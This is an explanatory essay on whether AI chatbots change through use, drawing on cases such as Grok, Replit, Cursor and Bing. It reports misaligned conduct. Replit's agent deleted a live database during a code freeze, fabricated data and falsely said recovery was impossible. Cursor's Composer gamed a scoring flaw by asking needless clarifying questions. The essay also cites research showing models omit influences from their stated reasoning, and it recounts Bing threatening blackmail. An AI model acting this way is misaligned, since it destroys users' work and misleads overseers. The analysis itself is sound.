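
xAI apologised late on Friday in a statement posted from Grok's account. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company blamed a change to the software around the model. From about 11 pm on 7 July, for 16 hours, this software had been giving Grok old instructions that xAI had withdrawn from use. By running experiments with different parts of the instructions, staff traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering,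 and the third asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

xAI said that these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included, when it should have refused. In a passage quoted by Wccftech, it added that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". On this account, trolls supplied hateful text and the instructions made Grok go along with it. Microsoft had also asked for "engaging" replies in Bing's system prompt.

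80,000 Hours suggests that search may have made Grok's replies worse. Grok could look up live posts on X, which by then included screenshots and discussion of its own worst replies. Branwen proposed the same kind of feedback loop for Bing. In Grok's case, as in Bing's, this is only a possibility, because outsiders don't know how the software chose what to look up.

### Did training on X users cause it?

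Before xAI published its explanation, several writers suspected that Grok's training had caused its behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their theories in *No, Grok, No*. One was that xAI had tried to extract a political ideology from clusters of X users whom Musk followed. Another was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one area makes it behave badly in others, as happened with Kaplan's harmful medical answers. The journalist Kelsey Piper joked that xAI had set out to make Grok "less woke" and had made it "seethingly hate Jews" instead, which could equally describe a change in training or a change in instructions.

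Mowshowitz thought fine-tuning was the most likely explanation. He was confident that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave this way. His argument about that line is reasonable, but he made it before xAI disclosed the withdrawn instructions, which are more provocative.

Tufekci blamed both the training data and the prompt. She pointed out that Musk had asked his followers for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and that their replies included conspiracy theories about Jews. His request is good evidence that xAI wanted to train on such material, but it doesn't show that a model trained on it was answering people on 8 July.

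Some of the confusion comes from the word "training". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training, "including how the model is told to respond", probably played a role. She counts instructions as training, so a reader can't tell whether she means xAI changed the weights. xAI was no clearer at first. The statement on Grok's account before the apology, which Mowshowitz quotes, mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". By Friday the company was saying that the model had nothing to do with the offensive posts.

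### What outsiders could check

The timing supports xAI's account. 80,000 Hours found that X users in Poland were getting crude replies from Grok on Tuesday morning, and 11 pm on Monday in California is 8 am on Tuesday in Warsaw. Mowshowitz also noted that, by all reports at the time, Grok was behaving normally in private chats. If the public and private versions ran on the same weights, which only xAI knows, the difference must have come from the instructions or the surrounding software.

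But some of the antisemitic replies came before the withdrawn instructions took effect on Monday night, so xAI's explanation doesn't cover them. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the weekend before, in which Grok wrote that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios and that critics blamed them for spreading progressive ideas. The change to the published prompt may explain these replies, but Musk had just announced an improved Grok, so new model weights could also be the cause.

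Some people compared the published prompt before and after the weekend. But according to xAI, the instructions that caused the problem on Tuesday were not the published ones. A published prompt is useful only if the company is running it and nothing else. People could also compare Grok's answers over time. MS NOW cites an NBC News finding that, before the update, Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. This is decent evidence that something had changed, though replies vary by chance, and it doesn't show whether the prompt or the weights changed.

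Grok itself told users that Musk had adjusted it to point out patterns in Jewish surnames, and after the apology it wrote that "we fixed a bug". These explanations are no better as evidence than Bing's accounts of its own memory.

xAI's account of 8 July is plausible and fits the evidence better than a sudden retraining does. A poster called Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that using instructions to push a model to the right would produce a "bundle of internal contradictions". That describes a bot that called Hitler both a hero and a monster on the same day. But xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" goes too far. The same three lines might have made another model rude without making it praise Hitler. Grok's weights allowed it to respond that way, and that disposition remained after xAI deleted the instructions.

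xAI drew the same distinction itself soon afterwards. Users found that its new model, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. As The Decoder (2025) reports, xAI added a comment on subjective questions to the system prompt and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The prompt could be changed at once, while new weights would take longer.

### Two changes that look alike in a chat

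GPT-4o's change was in its weights and Grok's, according to xAI, was in its instructions, but a user in a single chat could not have told which kind of change had occurred. Both changes appeared in new conversations without saved notes, and both ended when the company intervened. A quick fix is not good evidence that only the instructions had changed, because OpenAI needed only about a day to restore its old model.

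Well-informed observers misjudged the cause in both cases, if the companies' accounts are right. MacStories pointed readers to a change in ChatGPT's system prompt that might have caused the flattery, but OpenAI attributed it mainly to training. Mowshowitz suspected fine-tuning in Grok's case, while xAI's explanation was mainly a set of instructions.

The developer can easily settle such a question by running the same weights with the old instructions. A determined user could try something similar through the company's API, which lets her write her own system prompt. If the flattery continued under a neutral prompt, the weights would be the likely cause. But she would need to know that the API was running the same version of the model as the chatbot, and Abraham and Bucknall found that companies don't disclose this.

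### How conversations reach later weights

Users can affect a later model by rating replies, even if nobody trains on the conversation itself. In reinforcement learning the model writes new replies that no user has rated, so OpenAI presumably uses the old ratings to estimate how much people would like the new replies. OpenAI has not said how old the ratings behind the April update were. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, about one every ten weeks, so a rating probably takes weeks or months to have an effect.

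A developer can also use the chats themselves as training text. OpenAI may do this with chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user has turned off the setting that allows it. Training would then adjust the model to produce text like that in the chats, so the model could be affected by what the chats contain as well as by whether people liked the replies.

The fastest well-documented case is Cursor Tab, the part of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit as she types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that it handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion, the average score for showing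 it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training then moves the weights, θ, in the direction that raises the average score J:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the programmer's code, a is the model's action, such as showing a particular suggestion, and π is the probability of that action. R is the score, and E is the average over many real uses. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The weights move in that direction if the score is positive and the opposite way if it is negative.

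This calculation requires data on how users react to the current version of the model. After each adjustment, Cursor has to release the new version to its users and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. If a programmer rejects a suggestion in the morning, her rejection can help set the weights that produce the suggestions she sees that afternoon, along with other users' reactions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

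Tab completes code and doesn't hold conversations, but Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that programmers instruct in ordinary language. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it with automatic tests. In a trial with real users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

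Composer also picked up habits that nobody wanted, much as GPT-4o did. At one point it asked more and more clarifying questions before risky edits, because a flaw in the scoring meant it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the flaw after noticing that the share of edits was falling. A programmer might have wrongly thought that Composer had become more careful, or that it had learned from her complaints about a bad edit.

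| How use reaches the weights | What the developer collects | Delay before it can affect replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Probably weeks or months |
| Chats used as training text | The conversations, if the user's settings allow it | Until the developer releases a model trained on them, often months |
| Cursor Composer | Programmers' responses to the agent's work | About five hours |
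| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours |

Cursor is unusual. Jain notes that most other companies train on fixed collections of data or pay people to rate replies, and release a new model only every few months. But the method works, and other developers could adopt it. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each version would have its own weights, so a company's programmers could gradually change the model that they and their colleagues use without affecting anyone else's.

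### How long "frozen" lasts

A model's weights are frozen while it writes a reply, and this includes Cursor's models. The weights usually stay the same for a whole conversation, but a developer can install a new version partway through, and somebody who works with Composer all day may use two or three versions. The weights may also be different next week.

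## Chatbots that apologise and promise to do better

A chatbot can't change itself by promising to, although its developers can change it. Cursor's engineers, for example, can change their model within hours. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's database and then wrote that it had panicked. Around New Year 2026 Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls, and several news outlets reported that a fix was under way.

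### Lemkin's database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he blogged on 12 July about using Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language.

Lemkin soon complained of unwanted changes, overwritten code and made-up data. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote an apology email on the eighth day because he told it to. He thought the email contained lies or half-truths, but he ended the day fairly positive about the product.

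The agent then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The deletion seems to have happened at the end of 17 July, judging by Lemkin's thread of 18 July, which is reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, so it may have followed the apology by only a few hours.

Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A freeze is a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. His question stated the full accusation, and the agent agreed with it. In screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment", wrote that it had "panicked", and acknowledged ignoring an instruction to show him all changes first. Lemkin said it had also fabricated reports and user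 data, and had claimed that recovery was impossible.

The claim about recovery was wrong. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* notes that Replit was able to recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoes database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, understandably, because an agent that has just confessed to something terrible sounds frank. But the confession was no reason to trust what it wrote about backups.

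When the agent wrote that it had panicked, it was more likely producing what a guilty engineer would write to an angry client than describing a real panic. No record could confirm that it panicked. The word also suggests a lapse under pressure by an agent that normally behaves well, but Lemkin complained in his thread that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised too, and the company began separating the development database from the live one, so that an agent's mistake while building an app would not reach real records. It also made rollback safer, and Masad wrote on X that it was working on a mode for planning and chat only. These changes matter because Lemkin's freeze was apparently just an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still alter the live database throughout. Removing the agent's access prevents a deletion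 that an instruction only makes less likely.

### An apology on request

In late December 2025, people on X were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok was posting the results publicly. On 28 December it produced an image of two girls, whose ages it later estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. On 1 January its account posted a "Dear Community" note that expressed deep regret, admitted "a failure in safeguards", and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

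Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reports that Grok wrote the note after a user asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". In the replies, someone asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and that people should "Deal with it." Other users had it rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish character from *Star Wars*. The original apology was probably in Grok's context when it wrote the defiant version, since both were in the same thread. If so, Grok reversed its apology after a single further request.

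Grok also posted replies that sounded more like a company's. On Thursday 1 January it called the images "isolated cases" and wrote that improvements were under way. On Friday it wrote, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Landymore explains in *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children* that the Friday reply was to a user who had spent days reporting the problem to Grok. Customer service usually answers complaints this way, whether or not anyone has started on a repair.

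### How the replies became news

Reuters reported Grok's replies as news. In its early report, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’*, Mishra and Sriram (2026) wrote that "improvements were being made". Other outlets went further. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, quotes a *Newsweek* headline that Grok "Apologizes", a CNBC headline that it "is fixing" the lapses, and a line in *The Guardian* that attributed the work to xAI itself. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, wrote that Grok was "searching for solutions". IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* called the note a formal apology and dated it 28 December, although the post embedded in the article is from 1 January.

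CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* described an "admission" and wrote that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". It also quoted an official of RAINN, a charity that fights sexual violence, who criticised xAI for "saying" that the cases were isolated. The article's only source for that claim is Grok, so the charity was treating a chatbot's reply as xAI's position.

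Ball thinks Reuters mistook the "Dear Community" note for a company statement. The early Reuters text, though, quotes the replies about isolated cases and urgent fixes, not that note. Grok wrote those replies too, so the mistake is much the same, but the request for a heartfelt apology doesn't explain all of the coverage.

Parker Molloy objected within days in The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. She argued that such headlines let the chatbot take the blame while Musk and his executives avoid questions. Techdirt made a similar complaint and noted that Reuters had since changed its headline and added better reporting. Molloy and Techdirt both argue partly from the claim that Grok isn't conscious and so can't apologise. The objection to the headlines doesn't need this claim, because even a conscious Grok would have had to hear from xAI's engineers what they were repairing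 before it could tell anyone.

The reporters had some excuse, because xAI had posted a real company statement from Grok's account in July 2025, as KEYT reported at the time. The name on a post therefore didn't show who had written it. The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked xAI whether a spokesperson or the AI had written one of the January posts, and received the same reply that xAI sent to Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies."

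### What xAI and X changed

KnowTechie reported that a member of xAI's technical staff had publicly acknowledged the problem and said that the team was working on "tightening" the guardrails. Techdirt therefore went too far in writing that there was no evidence that xAI saw a failure or was changing anything. The staff member's statement is better evidence than Grok's replies because someone on the staff could have known what xAI was doing, but it described work still in progress.

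X's first official response was mostly about users. In a statement quoted in The Hitavada's *X To remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users*, X said it removed illegal material and that anyone who prompted Grok to make such material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Deleting pictures and suspending accounts don't affect how Grok answers other users.

Grok meanwhile kept producing images that undressed people. On Tuesday 6 January, *Wired* counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had posted in under five minutes. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period. Most of the later period came after the apology.

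The first large change came on 8 and 9 January, when Grok's account began to answer many requests with "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers" (Fortune, 2026). This message also came from Grok's account, but people could test the restriction it described, because users who hadn't paid no longer got their pictures. But Gold found, in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*, that anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, or make images for free on Grok's own website and app.

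On 14 January X announced that it had added technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, adds that X was blocking the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Gizmodo noticed that the rules differed depending on whether someone tagged Grok's account or used the Grok tab. On the same day Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal (ForkLog reproduces the post). His post didn't flatly contradict the apology, which concerned sexualised clothing and not nudity, but he did not endorse the apology's mention of a possible violation of US law.

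After these announcements, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later, according to Malwarebytes. Rival systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. With so few prompts, the decline from 82% to 67% could easily be chance. However, Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images on the same scale. This pattern fits a restriction on the public account better than a change in the model's tendency to make them.

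### Why a promise doesn't reach the next chat

A chatbot's promise to do better is just more text in its context, like the promise to be blunt that Nadia got in her first chat. It can improve the next few replies, since a model that has just written "I will ask before deleting anything" is somewhat more likely to ask. In a long session, later text can outweigh the promise or push it out of the context.

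When somebody tagged Grok under a different photograph on 2 January, the new thread didn't include the apology unless the software happened to retrieve it. Grok wasn't breaking its promise when it edited that photograph, because the promise wasn't part of that thread.

Lemkin's case is less clear because he was working on one project throughout. We don't know whether the apology email was still in the agent's context when it deleted the database. The email could have helped only if it was still there, and even then it didn't prevent the deletion.

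### How well models explain their own mistakes

A user who asks a model why it made a mistake gets more generated text, and the explanation can be wrong even when the model is under no pressure to make excuses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, and had learned to do the sum in a different way.

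Models also leave out things that influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Despite these results, a model's account of itself can sometimes reflect its actual processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept directly in a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it hardly ever reported one when he had planted nothing. In another test, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write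 that. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had also planted the idea of bread in its earlier activations, it more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier processing, even though the reason was false. The most capable models did best in these tests, and newer ones may do better still.

A model is better placed to report text in its context than to explain its own calculations. In May 2025 Grok told users that it "was instructed to address the topic of 'white genocide' in South Africa". CNBC got the same response from several accounts, and xAI then acknowledged that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Grok could have taken this from its system prompt without any insight into its calculations. A chatbot's claim about its instructions is therefore worth checking, but it may be false, as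 was Bing's claim that it stored every conversation. An explanation such as "I panicked" is much less useful, because it may not describe anything in the context.

Lawyers have relied on such statements too. Ball describes a copyright complaint against Google which says that Gemini "confirmed" that a novel by N.K. Jemisin was in its training data. Ball replies that Gemini has no way of knowing this. That is slightly too strong, since a model's ability to recite long passages is evidence, for the model as well as for everyone else, that it was trained on them. But the model's confession adds almost nothing to that evidence. The publishers' law firm said it was also relying on word-for-word passages.

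### When an apology is useful

It helps when a chatbot admits a mistake. The agent that deleted Lemkin's database would have been worse if it had denied doing so. If an agent writes that it ran a particular command, its owner knows which log to open and can stop it before it does more damage. Acknowledging an error can also keep the model from building on it within the same task.

A user can make part of a chatbot's promise last by saving it as an instruction. Suppose Nadia's agent pays a supplier twice, apologises and promises to check for duplicates. If she adds "check for an earlier payment before paying an invoice" to its instruction file, the agent will probably follow that line most of the time in later sessions, whether or not it apologised. If a double payment would ruin her, she should also have the bank require her approval for payments, which works even if the agent ignores the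 line.

Companies can also adopt a chatbot's words, or be held to them. If an xAI spokesperson had confirmed that the company was "urgently fixing" the safeguards, reporters could have quoted this as a commitment and asked about it a week later. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. A chatbot's statement can therefore create an obligation for its owner, even though it doesn't change how the chatbot behaves in the next conversation.

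### What a report of a fix needs

A report that someone has fixed a chatbot should identify what changed.

| What changed | Example | How a reporter could check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenAI reinstalled an earlier GPT-4o | Ask which version is running, and put the same questions to it in new chats |
| An instruction | xAI removed three lines from Grok's instructions | Ask for the text before and after, and whether it is the text in use |
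| A permission | Replit separated development from live databases | See whether an agent working on a test app can still alter live records |
| A filter or block | X stopped Grok's account from editing real people into bikinis | Try the same request through the account, the website and the app |

The Reuters test in January came close to this standard. Reporters sent Grok dozens of requests after the announcement, repeated the exercise, and tried the same prompts on competing products. Results from before the announcement would have shown more clearly how much the new measures achieved.

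Reporters could have described the situation accurately on 2 January, although no such test existed then. They could have written that Grok was producing sexualised images of children, that xAI had answered questions about it with an insult, and that the chatbot had written an apology because a user asked for one.

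## How the mistake distorts both alarm and reassurance

Both alarm and reassurance can come from taking what a chatbot wrote as evidence of a lasting change in it. Some people were alarmed because they thought that trolls had corrupted Tay, and others made much the same mistake when they were reassured that Grok was fixing its own safeguards.

| Case | Claim | Where the state was | Whom it reached | How long it lasted | Does the claim fit the evidence? |
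|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users taught it racism | Unknown; the copied tweets needed only the latest message | Unknown | Under a day, until Microsoft withdrew it | Unproven |
| LaMDA, 2022 | It was making progress in meditation | Possibly only Lemoine's own memory | Lemoine | As long as he brought the subject up | No evidence for it |
| Bing and Roose, 2023 | It fell in love with him | The conversation | Roose | Under two hours | Not as a lasting change |
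| Bing and yaosio, 2023 | It despaired at losing its memories | The conversation | yaosio | Five messages | No, it had no stored memories to lose |
| Bing and von Hagen, 2023 | It held a grudge for five days | A tweet that Bing's search found | Anyone whose question brought up the tweet | As long as search could find it | No, it looked him up |
| Llama 3.1 on Roose, 2024 | Chatbots remember him as an enemy | Most likely weights trained on text about Sydney | Anyone who prompted the model in the right way | As long as people use that model | Partly; it learned a story, not from a chat |
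| Nova and similar personas, 2025 | A relationship woke the chatbot | Saved notes, pasted text and the weights | Mostly one user each | Up to months | The character lasted, but nothing shows that the user changed the model |
| Agents on Moltbook, 2026 | They were evolving | The agents' files and the site's posts | Agents that read them | As long as the text stays | Partly; the text developed |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | It had become a flatterer | Weights | All its users | About five days | Yes |
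| Grok, July 2025 | xAI had retrained it into a Nazi | Instructions, according to xAI | X users who tagged it | 16 hours, according to xAI | Probably not, for 8 July |
| Replit's agent, 2025 | It panicked and was sorry | The conversation, at most | Lemkin | Until the text left the context | No evidence of panic |
| Grok's apology, 2026 | It was fixing its safeguards | One thread on X | People in that thread | Until somebody asked for the opposite | No; only xAI and X could do that |

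Only the claim about GPT-4o fits without much qualification, and in that case the developer made the change. How long a behaviour lasted also doesn't reliably show how much harm it did. Replit's agent, for example, could delete Lemkin's database without any lasting change in the agent.

### Plans, grudges and conversions

In the week of Roose's column, Bing also claimed to a journalist from The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft's employees through their webcams, and it told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, expose and ruin him. TIME reported both exchanges alongside those with Roose and von Hagen. Read together, they seem to show a single character that snoops on people, threatens them and tries to break up a marriage. Fortune wrote that the bot "has graduated from arguing with users" to professing its love for them, as though it had developed over time. Dazed's *Who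 hurt you, AI Bing?* introduced Bing by way of Lemoine and LaMDA, which is fair as the history of a debate, although nothing had carried over from Google's system to Microsoft's.

A plan that runs through several conversations has to be stored somewhere between them. Lazar's chat did not contain the text of Roose's, and Bing had no saved notes about either man. It could have found published accounts of one chat during another, but nobody has shown that it used them to continue a plan.

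The same alarm might be justified about an OpenClaw agent, which can write down a step one day and read it the next. An owner who suspects that it is working towards something can inspect its files. Many copies of one model could also behave alike without coordinating, because they have the same weights and would respond similarly to similar text.

The idea of a grudge leads people to take the wrong precautions. If you have offended a person, you can apologise or avoid them. An apology from von Hagen would have been lost when the chat ended, but deleting his tweet might have helped. The idea also suggests that only the offender has anything to fear, but Yaosio, Roose and the man who wanted to see *Avatar* had done nothing to Bing before they opened their chats.

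Conversion is the belief that a chatbot has acquired new values or abilities while in use and now brings them to every user. In March 2023 the US senator Chris Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and then made this knowledge available to anyone who asked. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect. Her *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* explains that the training data included a lot of text about chemistry, and that nothing inside the chatbot decided to study it. Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and that his critics were bullying policymakers out of regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange because she and many of the other critics, like Murphy, wanted companies to be more transparent and accountable.

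Mitchell was right about the mechanism, though "every sentence" goes a bit far, because nobody programmed the chemistry in by hand. Murphy reasonably worried that the public could now get advanced chemistry from a chatbot and the government was not ready. That worry doesn't require the chatbot to have taught itself anything. But his shorthand became the subject of the argument, and it also pointed to the wrong remedy. If chatbots picked up new subjects by themselves after release, a regulator would have to watch them in use. Since they learn chemistry in training, the developer can test for it before anybody gets access.

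### Leahy's warning shot

Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI safety company Conjecture, made the gravest of the well-known comments on Sydney. He told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot" and that Bing was the type of system he expected to become "existentially dangerous", meaning a danger to humanity's survival. He did not say that Sydney was learning from its users and would soon be out of control, so the correction about frozen weights does not refute his argument.

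His argument starts from how developers make these systems. Nobody wrote code telling Bing to threaten people. Training produced a huge mass of numbers that even its makers can't interpret, and further training then put what he called a "nice little mask" with a smiley face on it. An unexpected prompt can make the mask slip. A company had connected such a system to the internet, where it threatened users in ways the company hadn't intended. Competition would lead to more such systems, and later ones would be better at planning and at manipulating people.

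Every step of this is compatible with a model that retains nothing between chats. The November 2022 complaint even supports Leahy, because it suggests that the behaviour predated the public release and that Microsoft released the product anyway. Lu and colleagues later found that training ties models only loosely to the assistant role, which also supports the claim about the mask, although their models moved towards bards and ghosts as well as demons.

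His argument has other weaknesses. He called the systems "alien" and spoke of "clearly non-human understanding", yet Sydney sounded like a lovesick, resentful teenager, and its outbursts are mostly familiar from human writing. He also said that "we cannot bound what these systems do at all", but around the day after TIME's article appeared, Microsoft bounded Bing fairly effectively with a limit of five turns. Above all, the danger he foresaw lay in later and more capable systems. Sydney is good evidence that a large company could release a product that behaved in ways it had not intended, but much weaker evidence about how capable the later products would be or whether their developers would have better control of them.

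Von Hagen took a similar view of his own case. He told TIME that Bing's abilities were too limited for him to feel at risk of revenge, but that he was scared about the long term. Learning that Bing had merely looked him up gives a reader no reason to change either opinion.

### Russell's "marry me" goal

In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, arguing that language models "may be forming their own objectives" (Russell, 2023, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). He reasoned that training teaches a model to imitate people's choice of words. People choose their words with goals in mind, such as selling a product, winning office or persuading someone to marry them, so a model that imitates the choices may pick up the goals too. It may hold them as separate modes, much as a multilingual model picks up separate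 languages. In his account, something in a conversation then activates one of the modes, and the model chooses its output to achieve that mode's goal. Russell thought the goal in Roose's case was "marry me".

In Russell's account, Sydney's goal came from training and the conversation with Roose only activated it, which makes it a disposition in the sense used here. He also told the senators that language models have no memory except what they write into the context window. On this view, if Roose had closed the chat, the goal would have stayed in the weights until another conversation activated it.

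It is less clear that Sydney had a goal. Russell's evidence is that it kept returning to love although Roose tried to change the subject, but a program continuing its own earlier text would do that too. A system with a goal would probably try something else when its approach failed, and Sydney mostly repeated itself. Some people also repeat themselves when pursuing someone romantically, though, so a single transcript can't settle the matter. Russell himself said that we have no way to find out what a model's objectives are, which makes it hard to treat this transcript as showing one.

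His wider concern was persuasion. If hundreds of millions of people use chatbots daily, a slant in their replies could shift public opinion, and he gave the example of growing hostility towards China that makes nuclear war more likely. He also expected a model's goals to be inconsistent, so that it might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. The first danger requires a tendency that shows up in most conversations, while the second requires the model to follow each user's lead, which would divide people. Neither requires memory, and a shared tendency could do more harm than anything the model learned from one user, because everyone uses the same weights.

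### "It resets" and "the weights are frozen"

People who know that a chat didn't change the model can draw too much comfort from it. A chatbot with saved notes doesn't fully reset after a chat, and the user has to take deliberate steps to clear those notes. Willison found in 2025 that archiving a silly conversation would keep it from influencing later ones, after ChatGPT couldn't tell him how to opt out.

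Switching to another company's chatbot may not clear the notes either. Willison (2026) quoted a prompt from Anthropic's page for people who want to import their memories into Claude. The user gives this prompt to her old chatbot, which lists every memory it has stored about her, and she can give that list to Claude. If the list includes a note that she and Nova have a special bond, Claude may receive that too.

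A reset also does not undo what has already happened. Ending the session did not bring back Lemkin's records; Replit had to restore them. If a chatbot spends an evening encouraging someone's delusion, that person still has the delusion after opening a new chat.

Frozen weights mean that a conversation can't make the model worse or better, so whatever tendency produced the bad reply is still there for the next user. But the weights stay frozen only until the next release, so they are no reason to dismiss the possibility that what the model will write may change later. In Bing's first week, Microsoft wrote of daily releases, with larger ones every week, though it did not say whether any of them included new weights. In his column, as The Irish Times ran it, Roose expected the limits of what Bing would write to shift as the companies changed their models in response to feedback.

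### A hundred bad conversations a day

Suppose that people have a million long conversations a day with a chatbot, and that one in 10,000 goes badly:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

A hundred conversations could go badly every day even though the weights stay the same and nothing carries over from one chat to the next. That figure is invented, and Microsoft's two posts about Bing's long chats gave no failure rate.

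Someone who has one long conversation a day would wait an average of 10,000 days, or about 27 years, for a bad one. Microsoft's assurance that most users wouldn't run into the problem could therefore be true on a day when a hundred people did. Testing could easily miss the problem too. If a tester holds a thousand long conversations before the release, the chance that all of them go well is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. She would need roughly 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one.

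A false alarm can arise from the same figures. The daily count would vary by chance, typically by about ten, so a rise from 95 to 110 is no sign that the chatbot is getting worse. News coverage can vary far more. Journalists might hear about two of Monday's hundred cases and 20 of Friday's, because Monday's stories led people to post their own screenshots. The chatbot would seem to be getting worse quickly, even though its failure rate had stayed at one in 10,000.

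Suppose there are also nine million short conversations a day, of which one in a million goes badly. That adds nine bad conversations, for a total of 109. If the developer limits the length so that every long conversation becomes a short one, all ten million are short and the total falls to ten. This is a big improvement, but the chance that a long conversation goes badly is still one in 10,000, and the total returns to 109 when the developer lifts the limit.

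When Microsoft introduced its session limit, along with a cap of 50 turns a day, it noted that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It wrote that the context needs to be cleared at the end of each session so that the model "won't get confused". That is a reason to keep sessions short, and Microsoft did not claim to have repaired the model. Readers might still conclude that the limit cured the chatbot when the strange screenshots stop appearing. If the behaviour then came back with a higher limit, they would have no explanation and might suppose that the chatbot had relearned it.

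### Bad policy in both directions

The mistake also affects what companies and governments decide. Willison warned in 2024 that some companies may be banning chatbots because they think a model instantly memorises whatever employees type and could repeat it to other users. He worried more about lawmakers, who might be voting on the basis of "a science fiction idea" of how models work and could end up supporting measures against invented risks instead of real ones. He named no such law, so his concern was speculative, but Murphy's tweet suggests that it was not far-fetched.

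Willison also conceded that companies with such bans are "not 100% wrong". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had explained why a year earlier, in David C and Paul J's *ChatGPT and large language models* (March 2023). They wrote that a model does not automatically make what one person types available to others, but the provider stores the queries and will almost certainly use them for development at some point. The provider's staff or contractors may be able to read them, hackers may steal them, and a company with a different approach to privacy may buy the provider. The two advised people to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots.

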